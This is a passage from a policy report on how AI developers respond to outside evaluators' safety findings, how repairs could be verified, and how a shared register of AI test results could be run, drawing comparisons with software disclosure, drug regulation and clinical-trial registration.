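A finding counted as adverse only if it rested on empirical evidence and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Developers therefore can't easily dismiss these findings as outsiders' worries. But the frameworks mainly concern severe harms, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so the 86% figure is weak evidence of how developers treat reports of everyday errors.

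To count as having responded, the company had to publicly document a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The mitigation also had to be proportionate to the risk.

Suppose a government institute shows that a certain kind of prompt gets a model to help with a cyberattack. If the developer writes in its next safety report that it retrained a safeguard because of the institute's work, that counts, provided the new safeguard is adequate. Saying that it takes the matter seriously doesn't count, and neither does announcing a repair without mentioning the institute. Even if the institute itself reported that the prompt no longer worked, the finding would be among the 154 if the developer said nothing.

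The study also checked all 211 adverse findings for effects on policy. It found documented uptake for 40 of them (19%), but only one case involved binding action. Few officials had the power to bind a developer during most of this period. The European Commission's enforcement powers, for example, began only in August 2026, the last month the study covers.

### Silence and inaction

The other 25 of the 179 significant findings had a response that passed the test. If companies also dealt adequately with s of the remaining 154 without saying so, the true response rate is

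(25 + s) / 179

Companies would have dealt with more than half of the findings only if s were at least 65, or 42% of the undocumented cases. That is a lot of silent repairs, but not implausibly many. A company may not want to tell attackers which weakness it has just closed, or to admit a fault that could matter in court. It may also have found the problem itself before the outside report arrived. If Anthropic repaired the weaknesses in its internal monitoring that METR's March 2026 pilot assessment exposed, but told only METR, a study of public documents would record no response.

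Developers' safety reports are also an unreliable record of what outside evaluators contributed. Brundage and colleagues found that the reports vary widely in how they describe outsiders' involvement and often leave out details of the method. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies handle AI risks, also relied on public documents and notes that it probably underestimates what the companies do. It also cautions that a company that acknowledges a risk has not necessarily reduced it. Some of the 25 documented responses may likewise have been ineffective.

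Developers had less time to respond to recent findings. The study was published less than three months after the last findings of August 2026, and even conscientious software companies often take longer than that to fix a flaw.

Coding the findings also takes judgement, especially about what counts as "proportionate". One reader might accept a filter that blocks most harmful requests, while another might insist on retraining the model. If a more lenient reader accepted responses to 31 of the 154 findings (one in five), the share without an adequate response would fall from 86% to 69%. Moderate disagreement about coding would therefore not overturn the result. But the 179 findings do not represent 179 separate decisions, because many reports contain several findings and a single safeguard could address more than one.

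Casper and colleagues conclude that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding in a way that others can attribute and verify. The data support this conclusion well, and it is narrower than the claim that developers ignore evaluators. A hospital comparing a developer that quietly repairs every fault with one that repairs none would see the same public record for both.

Repeating the original tests would help to show whether developers who have not responded publicly have fixed the problems anyway. If a published attack still works on a model that is still on sale, the developer has not fixed the problem. If the attack no longer works, the developer may have responded, though an unrelated update could have had the same effect. Researchers would have to ask the companies about withdrawn models, using the kind of surveys and interviews that *Unmitigated?* proposes.

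Developers' earlier statements about outside evaluation put more weight on confirming claims than on correcting faults. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry group, says in its summary of a 2025 report that such assessments may help confirm safety claims, make methods more independent and supplement a company's expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly describes them as additional evidence for claims about abilities and safeguards. An evaluation could serve all these purposes even if no one had to fix the faults it found.

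### What software security records

Computer security has a longer history of handling unwelcome findings from outsiders. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher first reports a flaw privately to the company that can fix it and publishes the details later. The Zero Day Initiative passes such reports to software vendors, gives them 120 days to fix a flaw, and publishes the dates of the report and the release. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's role in finding software flaws, examined 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

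The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, past the deadline, but the data covered only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. The median time to fix an outside report on Google's Chrome browser was shorter, at 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026.

These figures cover only flaws that someone fixed and disclosed, a limit that *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out in similar measures. They therefore cannot show how many reports vendors ignored. Casper's study has nearly the opposite bias, because it misses repairs that nobody disclosed.

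*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) avoids part of this problem by following each flaw from the day of its first public report. MCP servers are programs that let AI models use outside tools and data. Their maintainers responded to 53 flaws as follows:

| Response | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority mitigation | 33 | 62.3% |
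| Low-priority mitigation | 8 | 15.1% |
| Reply, but no mitigation | 9 | 17.0% |
| No response | 3 | 5.7% |

Repairs took 37.3 days on average, and the flaws that remained open had been public for an average of 92.3 days. The researchers could see changes in the code, so they could count repairs that maintainers had never announced in a report.

Maintainers thus mitigated 77% of the flaws, whereas Casper's team found an adequate documented response to 14% of significant findings. These rates don't measure how responsible maintainers are relative to AI developers. The MCP study did not require maintainers to credit anyone, and a flaw in code has a definite location, while retraining may weaken a model's tendency to help with an attack without eliminating it. The comparison does show that outsiders can learn much more when they can see the repairs. It is also useful to separate "replied but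 did nothing" from "no response", because a company that considered a finding and rejected it is in a different position from one that never read it.

Some AI companies have not told researchers where to report their findings. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly recognised vulnerabilities specific to AI, although model providers were the most likely to do so.

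### From a finding to a remedy

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. Most of these mechanisms apply after an evaluator has finished a report.

The US National Transportation Safety Board offers a useful precedent for evaluators. It cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but when it addresses one to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and explain any refusal.

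A similar duty to reply would leave AI developers free to disagree, which matters because evaluators make mistakes and some repairs would do more harm than good. For example, a safeguard that blocked every question about poisons would also hinder pharmacists. The developer could give that reason publicly, and researchers would no longer have to guess what its silence meant.

Developers' voluntary promises have tended to cover their own results more clearly than other people's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that in one framework, evidently Anthropic's, the company promised to share evaluation results with the public, the government, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also promised to seek advice from outside experts, but the framework did not require third parties to replicate the results.

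*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Casper co-wrote, recommends making a named senior employee accountable for the company's reply. The company would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and a plan for doing so, then report its progress periodically. At least once a quarter, evaluators would list any outstanding recommendations in their own reports.

The right deadline depends on the fault. The Zero Day Initiative's 120-day deadline would be too long for an AI model that its developer might replace sooner, but retraining a model safely can take longer than changing a line of code. A developer could acknowledge a finding within days, limit access to the affected feature if the danger was serious, and make a lasting repair by the next release. Evaluators would also have to rank their findings because, according to *SoK*, most of the software flaws that researchers report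 in bulk remain unfixed.

A deadline has little force unless missing it has a consequence. In software security, researchers usually threaten to publish the flaw, which puts pressure on the vendor and lets customers protect themselves. Some findings about AI are too dangerous to publish, such as a working method of getting a model to help with a weapon. *Embedded Assessments* therefore proposes taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government body if the company's own governance fails. That last step achieves little unless officials have the power to act.

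### Checking the repair

When a company says it has fixed a fault, someone has to check that claim too. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company document its corrections and its reasons for them, and send both to the evaluator and to the body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the product where people use it and check that the repair had not caused related problems.

Retesting needs new questions, since the developer may have trained the model on the examples in the evaluator's report. It also takes many tries to show that a fault has become rare. If an attack fails in all of n independent tries, the highest success rate still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

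1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 tries, this comes to about 3%. An attack that worked 20 times in 100 before the repair and never in 100 tries afterwards has clearly become less effective, but it could still succeed about once in every 34 attempts. That rate would do little to deter an attacker who can try thousands of times.

A later update can also undo a repair, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks. METR's pilot at Anthropic was a one-off exercise with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. METR also had only a tentative plan to repeat its early 2026 study of four developers late that year. During METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let the evaluators extend their time on site from two days to six, but the extra visits were for resolving questions and weaknesses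 in drafts of their report, not for testing OpenAI's repairs.

In some other industries, inspectors are still on site when a problem is repaired. According to *Embedded Assessments*, the American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a banking regulator keeps a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Food and drug inspectors also make unannounced visits, which give a company less time to prepare. A permanent team at an AI developer could follow each repair to completion and notice if a later update undid it. But it would tie up scarce experts, and years of working beside the developer's staff could make the team less willing to criticise them. *Embedded Assessments* suggests that colleagues from outside the team review the team's findings.

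### Closing a case in public

When the Food and Drug Administration sends a company a warning letter about violations, it normally asks for a written reply within 15 working days. The agency can issue a close-out letter only after verifying the corrections itself. It publishes these letters, so a buyer can see whether a known problem is still open.

American audit oversight allows more secrecy. If the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board criticises an audit firm's system of quality control, the criticism stays confidential for 12 months and becomes public only if the firm fails to deal with it to the board's satisfaction. This rule gives firms a strong reason to act and avoids publishing faults they have already corrected. A similar rule could reward prompt repair of dangerous weaknesses in AI models, but it would be a bad rule for drug-dose errors, because patients could be harmed while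 the finding stayed secret.

The public needs less detail about a closed case than the engineers who repaired the fault. Kalkar and colleagues want every evaluation to produce a public statement of its scope, overall result and limitations. The companies involved would receive the details relevant to their responsibilities. For example, a business whose use of a model was evaluated would learn how well the model worked there without seeing the developer's trade secrets. An entry in a public register could add the date of the finding, the developer's reply and the result of the retest.

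None of this works if the original finding is vague. A developer told only that "the model's safeguards are weak" doesn't know what to fix, and an evaluator can't tell whether the problem has been fixed. *Learning from Other Models*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, draws a similar lesson from audits of companies' environmental and social records. Assessments that combine many factors under different standards may not produce results that people can compare or act on. A finding would need enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

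### Who has to prove what

Even with all these steps, a developer could keep selling a model until somebody found a fault in it. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* objects that this leaves the public to prove a system is dangerous, when the company should have to prove it is safe. Drug regulation puts that burden on the company, which has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so a serious unanswered question can keep the drug off the market.

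No available test can prove a general-purpose model safe. The essay itself quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that the institute's evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. A regulator that demanded such proof would in effect be banning these models. Some critics would welcome a ban, but it is a much larger decision than how to handle evaluators' reports. The burden of proof is easier to shift for a narrow use. Before selling a chatbot for checking drug doses, a company could be required to show that the chatbot's error rate was below a set limit on questions like those nurses ask, including questions that leave out the patient's weight.

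## How could a shared record of AI reliability be run?

Suppose a company publishes evidence that its drug-dose chatbot's error rate is below a set limit. A hospital considering the chatbot has to find that evidence, see how the company produced it, and learn whether other tests went worse. A shared record could help if developers, outside evaluators and customers filed their tests in one format, under agreed rules. Researchers have already built most of the format. It is harder to get people to file results they would rather hide, as experience in medicine has shown over the past two decades.

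### What an entry contains

LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, attribute the gap to the different software packages that put the questions and marked the answers. Their project, which belongs to a research network named the EvalEval Coalition, offers a common format for test results and a public database of them. A full entry would have eight parts:

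| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name and date, and the company or software that ran the model |
| Test | The version of the questions and the marking rule, or a hash if the questions are secret |
| Settings | The prompt, the temperature, the limit on answer length and any tools |
| Raw outputs | Every answer, with its mark |
| Score | The result, its uncertainty, and whether high or low is good |
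| Tester | Whether the developer or an outsider ran the test |
| Funder | Who paid, and what stake they have in the result |
| Omissions | Failed runs, excluded questions and other versions the tester tried |

Batzner and colleagues describe fields for the first six parts, and their format has free-form fields that could hold the last two.

Raw outputs take the most space, but they let other people find mistakes that a score doesn't show. Batzner's team reran three older models on 14 tests from HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford University, and compared the results question by question. On one test, the old and new runs each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but no questions in common. An update to a data-handling program had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its sample. On another test, the model Pythia had scored zero because its recorded answers were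 empty. It had begun each answer with a line break, which the software treated as a signal to stop. The team found both problems using the shared format, but needed HELM's own files to explain them.

Testers can't always reproduce a model's outputs later. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends archiving complete logs, because a model's behaviour may change even under a fixed version name.

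### One entry from registration to retirement

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to test version 3.1 of a drug-dose chatbot. Before the test, they register a plan to ask it 1,000 questions modelled on nurses' requests, once each. They publish a hash of the questions and the marking rule, and name themselves as the funder. They also state that they will call the chatbot acceptable only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its error rate is below 5%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous abilities, similarly asks evaluators to state which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance.

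The chatbot gets 42 questions wrong. Its error rate is 4.2%, with an interval of about 3.0% to 5.4%, so it fails. The hospitals publish the result with every answer.

The developer then challenges nine of the 42 errors, because their reference answers follow a dosing guideline that has since changed. Two pharmacists with no ties to either side agree. They also check the answers marked right, which the developer had no reason to do, and find one where the chatbot gave the outdated dose. The corrected count is 42 − 9 + 1 = 34 errors, or 3.4%, with an interval of about 2.3% to 4.5%, so the chatbot now passes.

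Batzner and colleagues propose that nobody edit an accepted record. To correct one, the hospitals would file a new record, and the old one would stay in the database with a pointer to its replacement. A retracted record would also stay, with a flag and a reason, so that people who had relied on it could see what had happened. If someone disputed a record, maintainers would flag it and invite the objector to file a rival result, but would not decide which was correct. That is sensible when two testers used different but defensible methods. But whether a reference answer is wrong is a factual matter, and a medical register would need somebody like the two pharmacists to settle it. Batzner's project had not yet had a dispute when the paper appeared, so the procedure is untested.

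Six months later the developer replaces version 3.1. The entry remains, marked as describing a withdrawn version, and the hospitals release the questions so that anyone can check them against the hash. Testing version 3.2 requires a new plan and new questions.

Registration is easier to cheat on in AI than in medicine. A three-year drug trial is hard to run in secret, but a tester could put 1,000 questions to a chatbot in an afternoon and register the test only if the result was welcome. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data, but acknowledges that their confirmation guarantees nothing. A stronger safeguard would be for a second organisation to keep a large pool of questions and draw the 1,000 only after the test is registered.

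Evaluation plans also change for honest reasons. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logged 147 amendments to its own plan and kept every negative result. It places registered and audited results in the top tier of evidence and single runs in the bottom tier. A register could show each score's tier, but readers would still have to read the amendments to judge whether they were reasonable.

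### What registration did for clinical trials

Medicine had the problem of missing results long before AI. A drug company could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. Researchers could later measure how much this distorted the published evidence because companies seeking approval for a drug must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration. The agency's files on 12 older antidepressants cover 74 trials. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and all but one of those appeared in a journal, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. Results from 23 of the 74 trials were not published. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the drugs' effects were 10% to 41% smaller in the agency's data than in the journals.

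Several countermeasures followed, including registration requirements in 2005 and an American law of 2007 that made sponsors of many trials post their results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, then compared the older drugs with four that the agency approved between 2008 and 2013:

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
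|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Overstatement of the drugs' effect in journals, in standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For the newer drugs, the agency's data gave an effect of 0.24 and the journals 0.29, so the published figure was still about a fifth too high. The worst case was vilazodone, for which the agency had seven trials, five of them negative, and journals had published only the two positive ones. Turner and colleagues list a registry number for both published trials and for none of the unpublished ones. The sample is small, however, and the newer trials were about three times as large as the older ones, so registration may not explain all of the improvement.

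In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, none of the trials had registered in advance, and 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 on, all of them registered before publication, and only 2 of 25 showed such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, which researchers might have presented as the main result if the trials had not been registered. An AI developer can select results in the same way by testing a model on 20 benchmarks and reporting only the best three.

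The study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that the later trials used tougher comparison treatments or had less industry funding. But approvals of new heart drugs had slowed since about 1998, so some of the later treatments may have been less promising.

A legal duty to report clinical trial results has not ensured that all of them are posted. The detailed American rules took effect only in 2017, ten years after the law, according to the FDA. In 2026 the agency found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rules had posted no results, which are due a year after a trial ends. On March 30 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers asking them to comply voluntarily. Citeline reports that fines can reach $10,000 a day, but only after a series of notices. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis*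 describes a campaign that used a public tracker to press 39 sponsors to comply. Their compliance rose by an average of only 2.17% in about three months, and the group blames weak enforcement for the widespread failure to report.

Still, clinical trial reporting has improved over the longer run. *Registration of published randomized trials* found that the registered share of published randomised trials rose from 25% to 52% between 2005 and 2015. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* found that the median delay before sponsors post results fell from 29 months in 2007 to 10 months in 2020.

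These measurements were possible because a regulator had a complete list of tests. AI has no such regulator, so nobody can calculate what share of developers' results is missing. Registration would create such a list from the day it began, and a registered test with no result would be visible even if nobody could demand the result.

### Ostrom's principles applied to test results

A register also needs rules about who may file, who decides and what happens to people who cheat. Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles, which she drew from long-lived fisheries and other commons, address these questions. Garrido-Merchán restates them for AI in general, and the right-hand column applies them to a register of test results.

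| Principle | Possible rule for a register |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Anyone may read. Only identified testers may file, and an entry without a model version doesn't count |
| Rules that fit local conditions and balance taking with giving | A company that advertises with registered results must file all its tests of that product. Secret tests have their own rules |
| Collective choice | Hospitals, developers and evaluators can all help change the required fields |
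| Monitoring | Checkers who answer to the members rerun a random sample of tests |
| Graduated sanctions | A missing setting earns a label, an overdue result a public notice, and a faked one suspension |
| Cheap, quick settlement of disputes | A small panel with relevant expertise rules on a challenge within a month |
| The right to organise | Governments recognise the register, and suppliers' contracts don't forbid customers to publish results |
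| Nested layers | Pharmacists run the drug-dose section, and a wider body sets the common format |

The principles fit some of these problems well. For example, monitoring by people who answer to the members addresses much the same concern as the rules on evaluators' independence. Garrido-Merchán thinks that benchmarks and shared software already do well on voluntary contributions and nested organisation. He rates graduated sanctions among the least developed parts of the AI commons, though this is his reading of the literature and not a measurement.

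The comparison with a fishery does not hold for sanctions. The communities Ostrom studied shared a local resource, and their members knew one another. A herder who put too many animals on an alpine pasture would meet the neighbours the next day and need the same grass the next year. A developer that files misleading results may never meet the nurses who rely on them. Exclusion hurts a herder, but a company that dislikes its results might welcome exclusion from the register, since it could still sell its product.

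The members would also be very unequal. Batzner and colleagues found that five companies make 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. Those companies know the most about the systems and decide who gets access to them. If one of them stopped cooperating, outsiders could still test its public products, but the register would lose all its information about the company's unreleased models. Garrido-Merchán warns more generally that a commons covering only one layer of AI, such as evaluation, is fragile when private owners control the layers it depends on. A register would therefore have to rely on people with power over developers to impose sanctions. Hospitals could refuse to buy a model with overdue results, and a legislature could fine its maker.

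### Databases that already exist

By May 2026, the database Every Eval Ever contained more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors had converted them from 31 formats, including leaderboards, papers and the logs of testing software. The database accepts incomplete records, which helped it grow quickly but leaves large gaps. Giving each format equal weight, Batzner's team found that only 23% of records stated the temperature, 27% the platform that ran the model, and 30% the number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate.

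*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes such gaps visible. It draws on Every Eval Ever and shows whether a result includes the settings needed to repeat it, how complete its documentation is, who reported it, and whether other reports agree. Policymakers can choose a plain-language view, which replaces a list of missing settings with a statement that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model.

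Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers had reported none of these settings and the outsiders had reported 16.6% of them on average. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. The field for a link to a registered plan was empty for every benchmark.

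Some of these gaps may come from the database's source leaderboards, which publish few settings, rather than from the testers. Either way, readers lack the information they need to repeat a test. The 98.2% figure is probably the most serious for a shared record, because it means there is hardly ever a second result to compare with the first.

Other collections are narrower. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis publish results from tests they run themselves, so their methods are more uniform, but each collection reflects one organisation's choice of tests. MLPerf, a common protocol from the industry consortium MLCommons, mainly measures how fast hardware and software run AI models. Its history suggests that competing companies can agree on how to measure speed, though this may not extend to measuring their models' mistakes.

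None of these collections shows what happens after a hospital starts using a model. In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of that problem, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on three workshops and 87 papers. It distinguishes six things to monitor: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. It describes the sharing of information about all six as immature. A developer often doesn't know how customers use its model unless the customers report back, and they may be unable to share their logs because the logs contain personal data.

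Databases of AI incidents fill part of the gap. Rao and colleagues list three, run by the OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each uses its own criteria, and workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Journalists may miss a chatbot that recommends slightly wrong doses to thousands of patients, though they would probably report one that recommended a dangerous dose to a celebrity. Participants were also unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw.

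Incident reports rarely show how often a system was used without trouble, so they can't replace error rates. Fifty reports about a chatbot could mean one failure in a hundred conversations or one in a million. Incident reports are more useful for deciding what to test next. If several hospitals reported wrong doses for patients with kidney disease, the next registered test could include enough of those patients to measure how often the error occurs.

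### Letting AI do the clerical work

Filling in eight parts for every test is tedious, and AI models could do much of it. In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Goldhaber and Sourbut propose using language models to trace claims of all kinds back to their sources. Their system has three layers. The first collects observations and records who made them, the second links claims to evidence and counterarguments, and the third helps each user decide what to trust.

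Goldhaber and Sourbut do not write about AI reliability in particular, but their idea transfers easily. Suppose a nurse manager sees an advertisement that claims 96.6% accuracy. An AI assistant could follow the claim to the register, find the corrected entry for version 3.1, and point out that the company now sells version 3.2. It could also find the earlier figure of 95.8% and the dispute that changed it, because the record they favour lets people add entries but not delete them. They see no need for a single organisation to store everything, and they let each user decide what to trust. A hospital could then ignore tests that a developer had paid for, while an engineer might accept them.

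Evaluation Cards already uses benchmark descriptions that a language model drafted from papers and online catalogues. But automated records will contain errors, and if 1% of 200,000 entries were wrong, 2,000 results would be false. Goldhaber and Sourbut propose checks, some of them adversarial, to limit invented sources. A further problem for a register of AI reliability is that the checking model may come from a company whose results it is checking, so each entry should name the model that helped write it. Goldhaber and Sourbut think the hardest part is getting people to use such tools, and they point to many earlier projects that achieved few of their aims.

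### Objections

Filing results in a shared register takes work, but anyone can read them, so everyone would prefer somebody else to do the filing. Garrido-Merchán notes that the richest companies gain the most from shared benchmarks and contribute the least to their upkeep. Every Eval Ever rewards major contributors with co-authorship, which attracts academics but won't persuade a company to file an embarrassing result. Large buyers have more leverage. If a hundred hospitals bought only chatbots with a test in the register, developers would file in order to sell to them, and small clinics could still read the results without contributing.

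Large contributors could try to dominate the register. If a developer filed 50 tests on subjects where its model does well and outsiders filed three on other subjects, an average over all 53 would mostly reflect the developer's choice of subjects. The register should show developers' and outsiders' results separately, and filing more tests should not give a company more votes on the rules. Developers would still have more staff to send to meetings about the format, though paying for hospitals and small evaluators to attend would help somewhat.

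A few entries, such as tests of hacking ability, could help attackers, so the register would list them without their details. The raw outputs of everyday reliability tests can expose patients if the questions come from real conversations, so the hospitals in the example wrote new questions modelled on the nurses' requests.

Storing results is cheap compared with producing them. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000 in computing, with a middle figure of about $220,000. They assumed short questions and answers, and left out AI agents, repeated runs and human marking, so the true cost would be much higher. Each researcher who reuses a stored result avoids a share of that cost. The register would spend more on checking results than on storing them. At ten minutes per entry, one person would need more than 18 years to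 check 200,000 entries, but about two months to check a random 1% of them. The sample would give a good estimate of how many entries are faulty, but most faulty entries would stay in the database until somebody challenged them.

Finally, people might treat the register as an official seal of approval, especially if it gave each model a single score. A model that is excellent at law and poor at drug doses could have the same average as one that is mediocre at both. The register could avoid this by giving a separate score for each subject and no overall grade. Reuel and colleagues' tool also assigns no grades or pass marks, though their stated aim is to make reporting choices visible without enforcing a particular standard. Even a detailed entry can mislead. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that benchmarks, most of which consist of single questions and answers,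 miss how people interpret and act on an AI system's answers. The same 3.4% error rate is more dangerous when a nurse never double-checks doses than when the nurse checks every one. An entry could at least state which users and conditions the test covered.

### One register or several

A single register makes missing results easy to spot, because everyone knows where they should be. It can also give each model one name. Reuel and colleagues had to match the names "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" before they could compare results from different sources. But whoever runs the only register decides what counts as a valid test. A government that cut its budget or a company that gained control of its board would damage the whole record.

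Several registers would be harder to capture than one, and each could specialise. Pharmacists, for example, know better than a general committee which dosing errors are dangerous. Competition could also improve the service, as it sometimes does among private standards bodies. However, a developer could file its tests wherever the rules were loosest, and a reader who found no result in one register would not know whether to check the others. The incident databases already have a mild version of this problem, since they use different criteria and their counts are hard to compare.

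A common index of planned tests could be combined with competing registers that publish the results. Most of the advantages of a central register come from the list of planned tests, which is small and cheap to maintain, while most of the advantages of competition come from how specialists store, check and explain the results. The index could list each test's model version, tester, registration date and due date, along with the register that will publish the result. Other organisations could keep copies so that no operator could remove an entry unnoticed. A hospital comparing two chatbots would then see any overdue test and its tester in the index, whichever register was supposed to publish the result.
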